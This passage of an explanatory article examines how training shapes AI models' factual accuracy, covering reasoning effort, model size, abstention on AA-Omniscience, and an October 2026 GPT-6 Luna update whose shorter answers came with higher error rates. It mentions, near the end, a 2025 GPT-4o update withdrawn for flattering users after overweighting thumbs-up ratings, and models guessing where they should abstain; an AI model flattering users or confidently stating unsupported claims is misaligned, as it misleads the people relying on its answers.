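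Reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may write for itself before answering, also varies between comparisons. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Luna matched the factual reliability of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only at higher effort levels. A fair test of training would run both models at the same effort. On AA-Omniscience, extra effort adds little accuracy once effort is already high. Fable 5.1 was 68% accurate at its maximum setting and 67% one step below, and GPT-5.5's two highest settings also differed by one point. These comparisons don't cover the larger step from no reasoning to some.

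Models also differ in size. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and suggested that the model's size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had recently said it had 3 trillion parameters. Most developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts, so Artificial Analysis plots its scores against size only for open models.

Abstention is a better guide to the effects of training than accuracy is. AA-Omniscience tests recall, so accuracy on it depends mainly on pre-training and model size, but whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer is largely a matter of behaviour. A very small model reached a rate of 1%, while GPT-5.5, the most accurate model of its time, reportedly had a rate of 86%, so size alone can't explain which models abstain. Wei and colleagues also showed that changing only the reward can make the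 same model abstain far more often. Fine-tuning therefore probably accounts for much of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, though we can't tell from the scores which stage or reward was responsible.

Outsiders can compare the stages of a model's training only if its developers release the model after each stage, as the OLMo 3 team did.

### An update that made ChatGPT less accurate

When a developer updates a deployed model instead of replacing it, fewer things differ between the two versions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. According to the release notes quoted in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the update was meant to make answers more concise and reduce excessive flattery.

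The new version also had higher error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's factual measures, according to Infobae, which cites an addendum to OpenAI's safety report. The rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. The six measures are probably the two rates for each of the three prompt sets in the August report.

OpenAI gives the error rates only in a chart, but the addendum has exact figures for its health tests. The HealthBench scores in the table include an adjustment that favours shorter answers.

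| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, average answer length | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

Shorter answers could raise one kind of error rate harmlessly. If the model only drops true but unimportant details, the false claims become a larger share of what is left. But the share of answers with at least one error would not rise, because no answer would gain a false claim. If *n* is the number of claims in an answer and *e* the chance that each is false, independently of the others, that share is

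$$
1 - (1-e)^n
$$

If answers contain 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of error, about 33% of answers contain an error. Shortening them by 12%, as on HealthBench, would lower this to about 30%. For the share to rise above 33% in the shorter answers, the chance of error per claim would have to exceed about 2.3%. So if the six measures are the ones used in August, the new version shortened its answers but also stated some false things that the old version had not.

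Without the figures, we can't tell how much worse it became. The six measures are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because each pair comes from the same answers. Three independent prompt sets would all get worse by chance one time in eight. The lower health scores make chance a less likely explanation, but they measure the overall quality of medical answers, and factual accuracy is only part of that.

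Infobae reports no explanation from OpenAI for the higher error rates, and its account leaves unclear whether the company retrained the model or changed its instructions. If OpenAI did retrain it, preference pairs favouring short, plain answers may also have favoured answers without qualifications, so that "probably 1918" became "1918". The model may also now check less before it replies. Either would be a side effect of rewarding style, much like the extra false claims that Lin and colleagues found after training on pairs that favoured detail.

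OpenAI has been more open about a training signal before. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and explained that it had given too much weight to immediate ratings, such as those from the thumbs-up button.
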